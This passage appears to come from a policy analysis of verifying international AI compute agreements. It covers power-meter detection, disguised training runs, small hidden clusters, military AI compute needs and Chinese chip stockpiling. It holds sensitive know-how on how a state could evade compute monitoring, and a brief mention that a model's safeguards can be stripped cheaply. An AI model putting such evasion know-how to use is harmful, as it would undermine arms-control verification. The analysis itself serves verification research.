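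The site-wide study is closest to what a verifier would want, because one meter on the incoming cable could cover the entire building. During training, all the chips alternate between calculating and communicating in step, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. During serving, requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so power use has no steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated both, allowed the rhythm to drift as it does in real runs, and found that a meter taking two readings a second was enough. A monthly electricity bill could not show the rhythm. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem, so a power company might be able to detect them. A foreign government would normally need the host's permission to install a meter.

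With a day of readings, the simulated meter caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest ones. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 870, compared with 1.1 in the earlier example of surplus compute. If 5% of sites were secretly training, the probability that a site with an alarm was one of them would be about 98%. This estimate assumes that honest sites behave like the simulated ones. Other kinds of computing can have a similar rhythm, and if 2% of honest sites ran them, the probability would be only 69%. In small trials, the best disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, so a state that used it would need a larger cluster.

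Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing has taken place. The energy that one operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same power reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's older A100 showing that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because less precise arithmetic runs faster.) The figure fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. At a site with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9% would come to about 52 million chip-hours a year, or 18 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

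### Why the distinction has weakened

Reinforcement learning has made training look more like serving users. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is almost the same work as answering a user. The chips that do this don't have to exchange updates at every step, so they don't have to be beside the chips that adjust the model. The experiments on real chips used conventional training and fine-tuning, so their detectors might do worse on a run that spends most of its time generating text.

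Other research work also makes frontier training harder to identify. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and the training of models that companies never release. An observer who watched only for one enormous run lasting months would miss most of this activity, although a developer can't make a frontier model without it.

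Training across several sites has also improved. Developers can make do with slower connections by having the sites exchange less data or exchange it less often. Baker and colleagues describe the growing success of such decentralised training as a problem for inspectors looking for hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, and that even sites with only hundreds of chips could be hard to exempt from monitoring. Coordinating sites still takes time and effort, so an honest company will usually prefer a few large ones. A state breaking an agreement would have a reason to accept these drawbacks, so the absence of a giant cluster is less reassuring than it used to be.

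The third difficulty is that owners use the same clusters for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, whereas in 2024 a larger share had gone to research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. If final training runs used less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2024, they accounted for less than a quarter of its total compute.

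Those are yearly averages for whole companies, and the balance at any one site can change quickly. SpaceX built clusters for its own AI models and now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. But when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model through its own service, the developer may not control the chips that run the model and so may be unable to move them to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. An ordinary lease, though, is not evidence that chips are for serving, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use for both research and serving.

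Hardware is changing in the same direction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its total compute grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure what the chips could do, not how their owners used them, but they suggest that new chips are improving especially fast at serving models. A new cluster with the best chips and the fastest links may therefore be meant for running agents, though a few years ago an analyst would have assumed it was for training.

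### What requires access to the site

An observer without access to a site can estimate its size and maximum compute, and can sometimes judge whether it is busy. The 2025 draft treaty says only that power draw, heat and network traffic at a site's perimeter can provide "some clues" about its operations.

Inspectors could establish much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Besides counting chips, inspectors could identify the network and check whether the cables match the plans. They could also read the code, which would settle what a cluster was running at the time. But Scher and Thiergart observe that this code may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, so many states would refuse. As a compromise, inspectors could read the code once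 while recording the chips' power use, then compare later readings with that recording. Kimpson's experiment tests this idea.

Continuous monitoring is further off. To verify use precisely, every chip might need its own sensor. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024, so this would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Measurements made by the chips themselves could be the most precise, but only if both sides trusted the chips.

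Baker and colleagues think that classifying work as training or serving is too coarse to verify compliance by itself. For example, a rule might permit one kind of training and forbid another, and a power reading would look the same for both.

### Training and its purpose

Proof that a government's cluster was training a frontier model would show that the government could make advanced AI, but not that it had decided to use it for military or prohibited ends. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX all train such models to sell or to use in their products. The calculations are the same whether the model learns from novels or from radar manuals, and a bank and an army may later use the same general model. A training cluster has no part as hard to explain as the lines for filling bomblets at Stepnogorsk, which no drug factory needs.

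The methods that states are most likely to accept reveal the least about a model's purpose. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their readings give no access to a model, its data or its code, because operators want to protect all three. But an inspector would have to examine those same things to learn what the model was for.

Proof of training would matter more if an agreement banned training above a certain size, because the run would then be a breach whatever its purpose. It would also matter if the government had declared that the site only served users. A false declaration is a better sign of weapons intent than a large cluster, as it was in Iraq, though commercial secrecy or fear of sanctions could also explain it.

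To learn a cluster's purpose, inspectors would probably have to ask the people involved. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a state would struggle to make that many people tell the same false story in interviews. A secret project could use a smaller and more carefully chosen team, and the number of people it needs may fall as AI systems do more of the research.

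## Whether prohibited or military AI work needs conspicuous compute

A hidden AI programme will produce a visible surplus of compute only if its work needs a lot of compute (premise 5). That premise was already doubtful for uranium, because enriching enough for a bomb takes about a twentieth of the work needed to enrich a year's fuel for a power reactor. It is weaker still for most military uses of AI. One large Huawei data centre could supply the compute used to make DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about two days. A foreign army wouldn't need even that much compute, because anyone can download the finished model.

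### Compute by type of work

The Huawei data centre is the campus in Inner Mongolia that Cottier and Bye studied, at Horinger. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. With the chip speed and 30% utilisation of the earlier one-gigawatt example, its yearly output is:

81,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 30% × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP

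Horinger is big, but has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Type of work | Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Horinger's yearly output | Time at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting and drones | Segment Anything, a civilian image model | 6 × 10^21 | 0.0008% | 4 minutes |
| Biological design | ESM3, a civilian protein model | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.14% | 12 hours |
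| Military planning, intelligence and cyber operations | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.5% | 2 days |
| Training beyond an agreed ceiling | Lowest ceiling proposed | 10^24 | 0.13% | 12 hours |
| Training beyond an agreed ceiling | Highest ceiling proposed | 10^27 | 130% | 16 months |

The R1 estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives a similar estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B. EvolutionaryScale published the ESM3 figure in 2024. Meta reported training Segment Anything on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 68 hours, which is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation.

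The civilian models are only stand-ins for military ones, which could need more or less compute. Developers also use more compute on experiments than on the final training run. Even if R1's whole development took ten times the compute of its final run, it would still take only about 5% of a year's compute at Horinger.

The compute needed for automated AI research, in which AI agents do the work of human researchers, depends on how many agents there are and what they test. If each agent uses 10 million tokens a day, running 1,000 agents would take between 80 and 520 H100s at the rates in the earlier examples. Their experiments could take far more than that, or very little if they were looking for better algorithms on small models.

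A state may need no training compute for cyber operations. In September 2026 an American AI developer found that the newest downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee describes this finding and adds that a user could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The two chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the comparison came from a competitor of Zhipu that had little to gain by overstating its model's abilities.

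### How small a cluster could break a ceiling

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the ceilings in four proposed international agreements. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another would ban them above 10^25, and two set the limit at 10^27. On the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, a state would reach them in these times:

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
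|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 13 months | 39 days | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 10^25 | 11 years | 13 months | 39 days | 4 days |
| 10^27 | 1,070 years | 107 years | 11 years | 13 months |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 MW, because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. The 10 MW limit is based on one open study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

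A single container could therefore exceed the lowest ceiling in about a year. The draft agreement that contains this ceiling accounts for this by prohibiting any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would take nearly seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, which the same 16 chips could reach in eight months.

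Only the 10^27 ceiling clearly requires a conspicuous site. Even there, *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out a state hiding between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, though it considers the upper end difficult. Electricity might not reveal the site either, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough for 100,000 H100s, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

### What armed forces buy

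Most of the public evidence on military AI purchases comes from China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has studied thousands of these requests. Its *China's Military AI Wish List* covers requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds that the PLA is pursuing AI in every domain of warfare. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition among the uses.

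When the PLA wants a large language model, it generally asks for a commercial one. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several requests cited in the congressional report. In October 2024 the PLA sought to run Zhipu's models on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would use DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and in May it asked for four families of commercial models that could run without an internet connection. A July request was for help with medical records.

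The PLA sometimes requests very little hardware. The clearest example in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 and planned to use DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Sixteen chips are 0.02% of Horinger's capacity and exactly the number that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The PLA has published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023, but McFaul and Bresnick say the documents can't show how much it uses in total.

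They also say that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the state. This matters for the argument from surplus because, if the PLA uses the same models as Chinese shops and hospitals, the expensive training was already done for commercial reasons, and no method of accounting would count any of it as military.

Chinese military researchers often train specialised models through distillation, a shortcut in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, draws on more than 80 papers and patents that show researchers training domestic systems this way, using OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that distillation yields small models that run on local machines.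 Most of the compute behind such a model was in American data centres, so a count of Chinese chips would miss it.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that nearly three-quarters of 338 organisations that won AI-related military contracts reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state companies or defence research institutes. These older organisations may well train their own targeting and sensor models.

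A government wouldn't advertise its most secret project for tender, so all of this evidence would miss it. Requests also show what a unit wanted, which may not be what it received. They are good evidence that ordinary military AI needs few chips, but they do little to rule out a larger programme.

The United States also buys from commercial developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, so its contract was worth at most about 0.5% of a year's compute spending at that rate. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports CSET researchers' complaint that American defence purchasing has long been extremely slow. Slow purchasing delays the use of commercial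 models but doesn't increase the compute they need.

### What three years do to a fixed capability

The compute needed for any particular capability falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

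Three years at that rate would cut the cost by a factor of 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200. If the number of chips fell in line with the cost, an intelligence agency that needs 100,000 H100s to run a system today would need 46 after three years.

That is probably too optimistic for the agency. The decline slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. At the slower rate throughout, the agency would still need about 960 chips after three years. Prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and companies accept lower margins, neither of which reduces the computation required. But even if the number of chips needed fell only threefold a year, the agency would need 3,700 after three years, well below the size that satellites reliably find.

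These figures describe the cost of running a model. Estimates of how fast training compute requirements are falling vary widely. Epoch AI researchers calculated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance fell a little under threefold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the fall is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up with others. The post leaves out many proprietary models because their training compute is unknown, so it deserves less weight.

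The usefulness of a 10^27 FLOP ceiling depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a state could reach the same capability three years later with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about five months. If it falls 16-fold a year, 100 H100s could do it in about three months. The larger cluster would still need a building that inspectors could look for, but the smaller one could fit in a shipping container.

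Running the resulting model may take even less compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

An agreement could lower its compute ceiling every year as algorithms improve, but each reduction would leave more small clusters large enough to exceed it. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Much of that research needs very little compute, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and the tracking of chips from factory to data centre could still work if a state split its development among small clusters.

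### Work that would still need compute on a national scale

The falling cost of a fixed capability does not help a state that needs to be ahead. A five-month-old cyber capability may find only vulnerabilities that defenders with newer models have already fixed. The same is true of any contest in which the other side keeps improving, and the cost of competing in those contests is rising. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running frontier models costs several times more each year, even though the price per token keeps falling. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a current annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about six times what Horinger cost to build.

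A secret race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual work, would presumably need spending on this scale. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, if Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger is right. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that only about a million of the world's chips are hard to trace to an owner, so a hidden project the size of Colossus 2 would need more than all of them. It would also need thousands of tonnes of equipment and many electricians. Algorithms could improve enough to make such a project much smaller, but a government that wanted to win couldn't count on that.

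Running many agents also takes a lot of compute. A million agents using 10 million tokens a day each would need between 78,000 and 520,000 H100s. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they used cheap models. A million concealed agents would be about one in every 2,000 of these. They would fill a large data centre and still be hidden among civilian agents, much as the Soviet weapons plants were hidden in an industry that made a million tonnes of animal feed.

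### Prohibitions that surplus compute could help to enforce

Whether a large site looks like surplus capacity depends on how much compute the country already has. A hidden project using 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about 5% to the compute inside China and 0.7% to that of the United States. The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute is many times larger than that 5%, so the estimate couldn't reveal the project. In a country with only 50,000 H100-equivalents, the same project would triple the total, and outsiders could reasonably ask what it was for. Such a country could also rent compute abroad.

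Surplus compute is of little use as an indicator of weapons intent. It can't help enforce a ban on military planning systems, cyber operations, targeting models or biological design models, because a state can run all of these on too few chips for anyone to notice. It also can't help enforce training ceilings of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. It might help enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP or higher, or a ban on pursuing superintelligence, mainly in countries with few chips of their own.

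An agreement could also limit capacity directly. Two of the four proposals with numerical ceilings set maximum processing speeds as well, of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. If such a limit applied to what a cluster could do, inspectors wouldn't have to estimate civilian need or infer intentions. Having an oversized cluster would itself breach the agreement, just as having a plant able to make a tonne of certain chemicals a year breaches the Chemical Weapons Convention.

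A ban on frontier training would at first leave honest countries with the largest compute surpluses. OpenAI and Anthropic each devoted about half or more of their compute to research and training in 2025, and much of that hardware would have no permitted use on the day a ban took effect. Companies would need time to switch the chips to serving users, and until they had, a surplus would be almost no evidence of cheating. A country that was still building new training clusters several years later would be much harder to excuse.

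## Chinese stockpiling of advanced chips before export controls

Chinese companies have several times rushed to buy American AI chips shortly before the US government restricted them. The timing of such purchases might be better evidence of what a government intends than the amount of compute in its country, which is weak evidence. But a company that sells advertisements would want to buy chips before its supply stopped, just as a government preparing for war would.

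Chips stockpiled for later use add no computing capacity until they are installed, and that capacity may or may not be surplus. Unlike oil and metals, which stay useful in storage for years, AI chips lose value because newer chips do more work for the same money. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a chip stored for four years is worth about a quarter of its original price. Chips therefore make a poor long-term reserve, and most buyers should want to install them quickly.

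### Nvidia chips bought before each control

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. Nvidia's forecast for that quarter included about $400 million of Chinese sales that the rule might stop, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Broader controls followed in October. Coinspeaker's *Baidu Says US Chip Restriction Will Have ‘Limited Impact’ on Business Operations* reported that a month later an executive at Baidu, the search company, said it had "already stocked enough in hand" for the near term. Baidu did not say how many chips it had stocked.

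Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips to satisfy the rules. The Financial Times' *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (August 2023) described a rush to buy them before the United States tightened the rules again. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024, according to the summary in Malay Mail. The United States restricted both models in October 2023 and applied the rule to Nvidia almost at once instead of after the planned 30 days, so much of the $4 billion order probably never arrived in its original form.

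Chinese companies still received a substantial number of chips. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips because it had been first to order the H800 (Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023)). He thought the stock would last at least a couple more generations of Tencent's Hunyuan model. Baidu also said that month it had enough chips for the near term, according to Fortune (2023). Both companies wanted to reassure investors about the controls, so they had a reason to make their stocks sound large.

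Chinese companies next rushed to buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion (Fortune, 2025). Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban.

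The reported $16 billion of H20 orders was probably real, because it roughly matches Nvidia's own figures. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the notice, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, which brings the total to $15.1 billion. Nvidia delivered less than a third of that total during the quarter, so Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* was wrong to treat the $16 billion as money spent.

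At the average price of 2024, $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000 H20s. Their arithmetic power equals that of only about 57,000 H100s.

### Memory, machines and dies for Huawei

Chinese companies also stockpiled the parts and machines needed to make AI chips. One of these parts is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling this memory from Samsung in anticipation of US restrictions, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. The US imposed the restrictions in December. SemiAnalysis later estimated China's stock at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

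Huawei also acquired many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not legally make them for Huawei, but it made them for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and the United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government sources, put the number at more than 2 million, while SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million.

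SemiAnalysis estimates that those dies were enough for 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs. The 910Cs alone would equal about 800,000 H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 for all Chinese-made chips. Much of what analysts count as China's domestic production may therefore have come from stockpiled Taiwanese silicon.

This is the most suspicious part of the record, because it apparently involved a false customer and ended with Huawei, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. However, Huawei was under sanctions and had to hide such purchases whatever it wanted the chips for, much like the company that ran Iraq's chlorine works at Fallujah. Huawei has also been selling its AI chips to Chinese customers, who in September 2026 wanted more than it could make.

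Purchases of chipmaking machines rose at about the same time. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, made 8% of its system sales to China in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, when new Dutch licensing rules took effect. China's share reached 49% in early 2024. According to the industry association SEMI, China's spending on all chipmaking equipment rose from $36.6 billion in 2023 to $49.6 billion in 2024.

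ASML said the jump came from a backlog: it had been filling fewer than half of its Chinese orders, and could ship the backlog once customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Stockpiling and the backlog probably each explain part of the jump. The machines can run for decades, and many of them make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so most of this spending went on future capacity rather than a stock of AI chips.

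### Beijing turns chips away

Washington was the main obstacle to Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips until 2025, but since then it has often been Beijing. In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025). The administration followed in August with a plan to take 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter just ended, according to another Fortune report (2025). In September China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D (Bloomberg Government, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips*, 2025).

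China also restricted purchases of the much stronger H200 after the United States allowed them. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the chip, with 25% of each sale going to the US government. The Information reported that Chinese officials called in the biggest technology companies that week to discuss whether to allow the purchases. The United States moved to case-by-case licensing in January 2026 and had cleared about ten companies by May, but China's planning agency also had to approve every purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* described the first meaningful deliveries in August, of roughly 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

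By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their combined compute was roughly a third of what ChinaTalk counted inside China, but most of them were probably Nvidia's unsold stock, not a Chinese stockpile. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, that would pay for only 120,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000.

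Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter.

Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to buy a less powerful card that needs no such licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each, and all Chinese orders together exceeded 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia reportedly expected to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One source said that buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they ordered, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards out of 6 million. Deliveries are therefore a better basis than orders for estimating stocks.

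### Four explanations and the record

The purchases could have been commercial insurance, a state reserve, speculation by resellers or preparation for military use. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Timing | Buyers | Installed or stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | Rushes when a cut-off seems near | Companies with AI products | Mostly installed, with a limited buffer |
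| State-directed reserve | Steady buying, and more whenever sales are legal | State bodies, or companies under instruction | Stored centrally, or in reserve at many sites |
| Resale | Buying when unofficial prices are rising | Traders and small companies | Stored briefly, then sold |
| Military use or conflict | Buying on a military schedule, even with no control in sight | Defence organisations or their fronts | Installed at protected sites, with spares |

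The Nvidia purchases are best explained as commercial insurance against a ban. The known buyers were mostly internet companies with hundreds of millions of users, and they bought most heavily when a ban seemed likely. They also discussed their chip stockpiles with investors. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported the Baidu and Tencent stockpiles as business news in 2023, which would be unusual if they were meant to be secret.

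There is less evidence about whether the chips were installed. In May 2025 Lau said that Tencent's earlier purchases would be useful for its AI strategy, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* describes the company using them for advertising, with enough left to train several more generations of models. That suggests Tencent was using some chips and holding others in reserve. Nobody outside Tencent knows how many were still in boxes. China's idle data centres don't show whether chips were being stockpiled, because installed chips can also be idle for lack of customers.

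China's handling of Nvidia's H200 is strong evidence against a state reserve of finished Nvidia chips. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors, whereas a government building a reserve would have welcomed the chips. A state reserve of memory, dies and chipmaking machines is more plausible, since the government finances much of the chip industry and wants it to survive without foreign supplies.

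Resale explains some of the trade. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Anyone who had stored one could have made a large profit despite its age. Buyers may be paying less than the asking price, however. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university that bought two H200 cards that month for 437,350 yuan each. At that price eight cards would total about 3.5 million yuan, although a server also needs other parts. Resellers are very unlikely to account for orders as large as ByteDance's.

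Military preparation is harder to rule out, because armed forces can use commercial models and chips. But the published requests from China's military are mostly for small amounts of hardware, and a government expecting war soon would probably not leave 600,000 good chips uninstalled. Beijing controls Hong Kong and could seize the chips there, but they would be useless until someone found the buildings and electricity to run them. A government expecting war in ten years might reasonably keep American chips out to build up its own manufacturers, but so might a government that only wanted a strong chip industry.

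A company might also stockpile chips because it fears a war that it has no part in planning. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a conflict there would cut off buyers everywhere. A company that fears a war can therefore make the same purchase as one that is helping to prepare for it.

### Controls create the rush

The purchases that US analysts treat as a signal are hard to interpret mainly because Washington's own policy can prompt them, since any buyer who expects export controls has a reason to hurry. Suppose that, in a year when nobody expects a ban, 60% of states preparing for conflict make unusually large purchases and 10% of other states do. The likelihood ratio is 6, so such a purchase raises the probability that a state is preparing for conflict from a base rate of 5% to 24%. If everyone expects a ban, the shares might be 95% and 85%. The ratio is then 1.1, and the probability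 rises only to about 5.6%.

Stockpiling may also lead to further controls. If imports of a permitted chip jump, officials may conclude that the rule has a loophole and close it. Buyers who have learned to expect this will order the next permitted chip even faster. Chinese companies moved from the A100 to the A800 and then to the H20, so by 2025 they had good reason to think that no permitted chip would remain available for long.

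Demand for DeepSeek's models was a second confounder in early 2025. The cheap and capable models became popular in January, and Reuters attributed the surge in H20 orders to them, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Companies that wanted to run the models and companies that feared a ban would have bought the same chip in the same weeks, so the orders alone are not enough to distinguish the two motives. Chips left in storage rather than installed quickly would have pointed to fear of a ban instead of demand for DeepSeek.

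Purchases made when no restriction is expected would be more informative, as would a rush for goods that nobody plans to restrict, such as backup generators for military computing sites. Analysts could also compare Chinese companies' purchases with those of similar companies elsewhere. After the 2023 reports, Nvidia said that internet companies routinely spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and order many months ahead (Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, but American companies' purchase commitments show that such large advance orders are routine.

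### Japanese aviation fuel in 1940

Japan's purchases of American oil before the attack on Pearl Harbor show both the value and the limits of stockpiling as a warning of war. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States. A 1934 Japanese law required oil companies to hold six months' supply, and foreign governments reasonably concluded that the purpose was military. In the summer of 1940, unusually large Japanese orders for aviation fuel alarmed American officials.

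In July 1940, the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel of 87 octane or higher. Japanese aircraft could fly on slightly lower grades, and in the next five months Japan bought several times as much 86-octane fuel as before, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize* (1991). Nvidia's Chinese customers similarly stocked up on the A800 and H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls.

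The officials who saw a military purpose in Japan's oil stocks in 1940 were right, but the stocks were a poor guide to when war would come. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Japan's oil inventories peaked at about 51 million barrels in 1939 and had fallen to 49 million by April 1941, eight months before Pearl Harbor. An analyst waiting for a final build-up would have missed the approach of war. Japan had also been fighting in China since 1937, so the probability of a wider war was already high without any evidence from oil.

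The controls also affected the outcome. When the United States cut off oil altogether in the summer of 1941, Japan's navy had enough for roughly two years, and its leaders knew their position would weaken every month. That was one reason they chose to attack, so the stockpile isn't clear evidence that they had already decided to.

Stockpiling chips is a weaker warning sign than stockpiling oil. Ships and aircraft burn fuel, so a navy that expects to fight must store it. Running a targeting model doesn't use up a chip, and most military AI needs few chips. But a country cut off from new chips falls further behind each year, which could put its leaders under time pressure similar to that of an oil cutoff.

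### Military concern and commercial hedging

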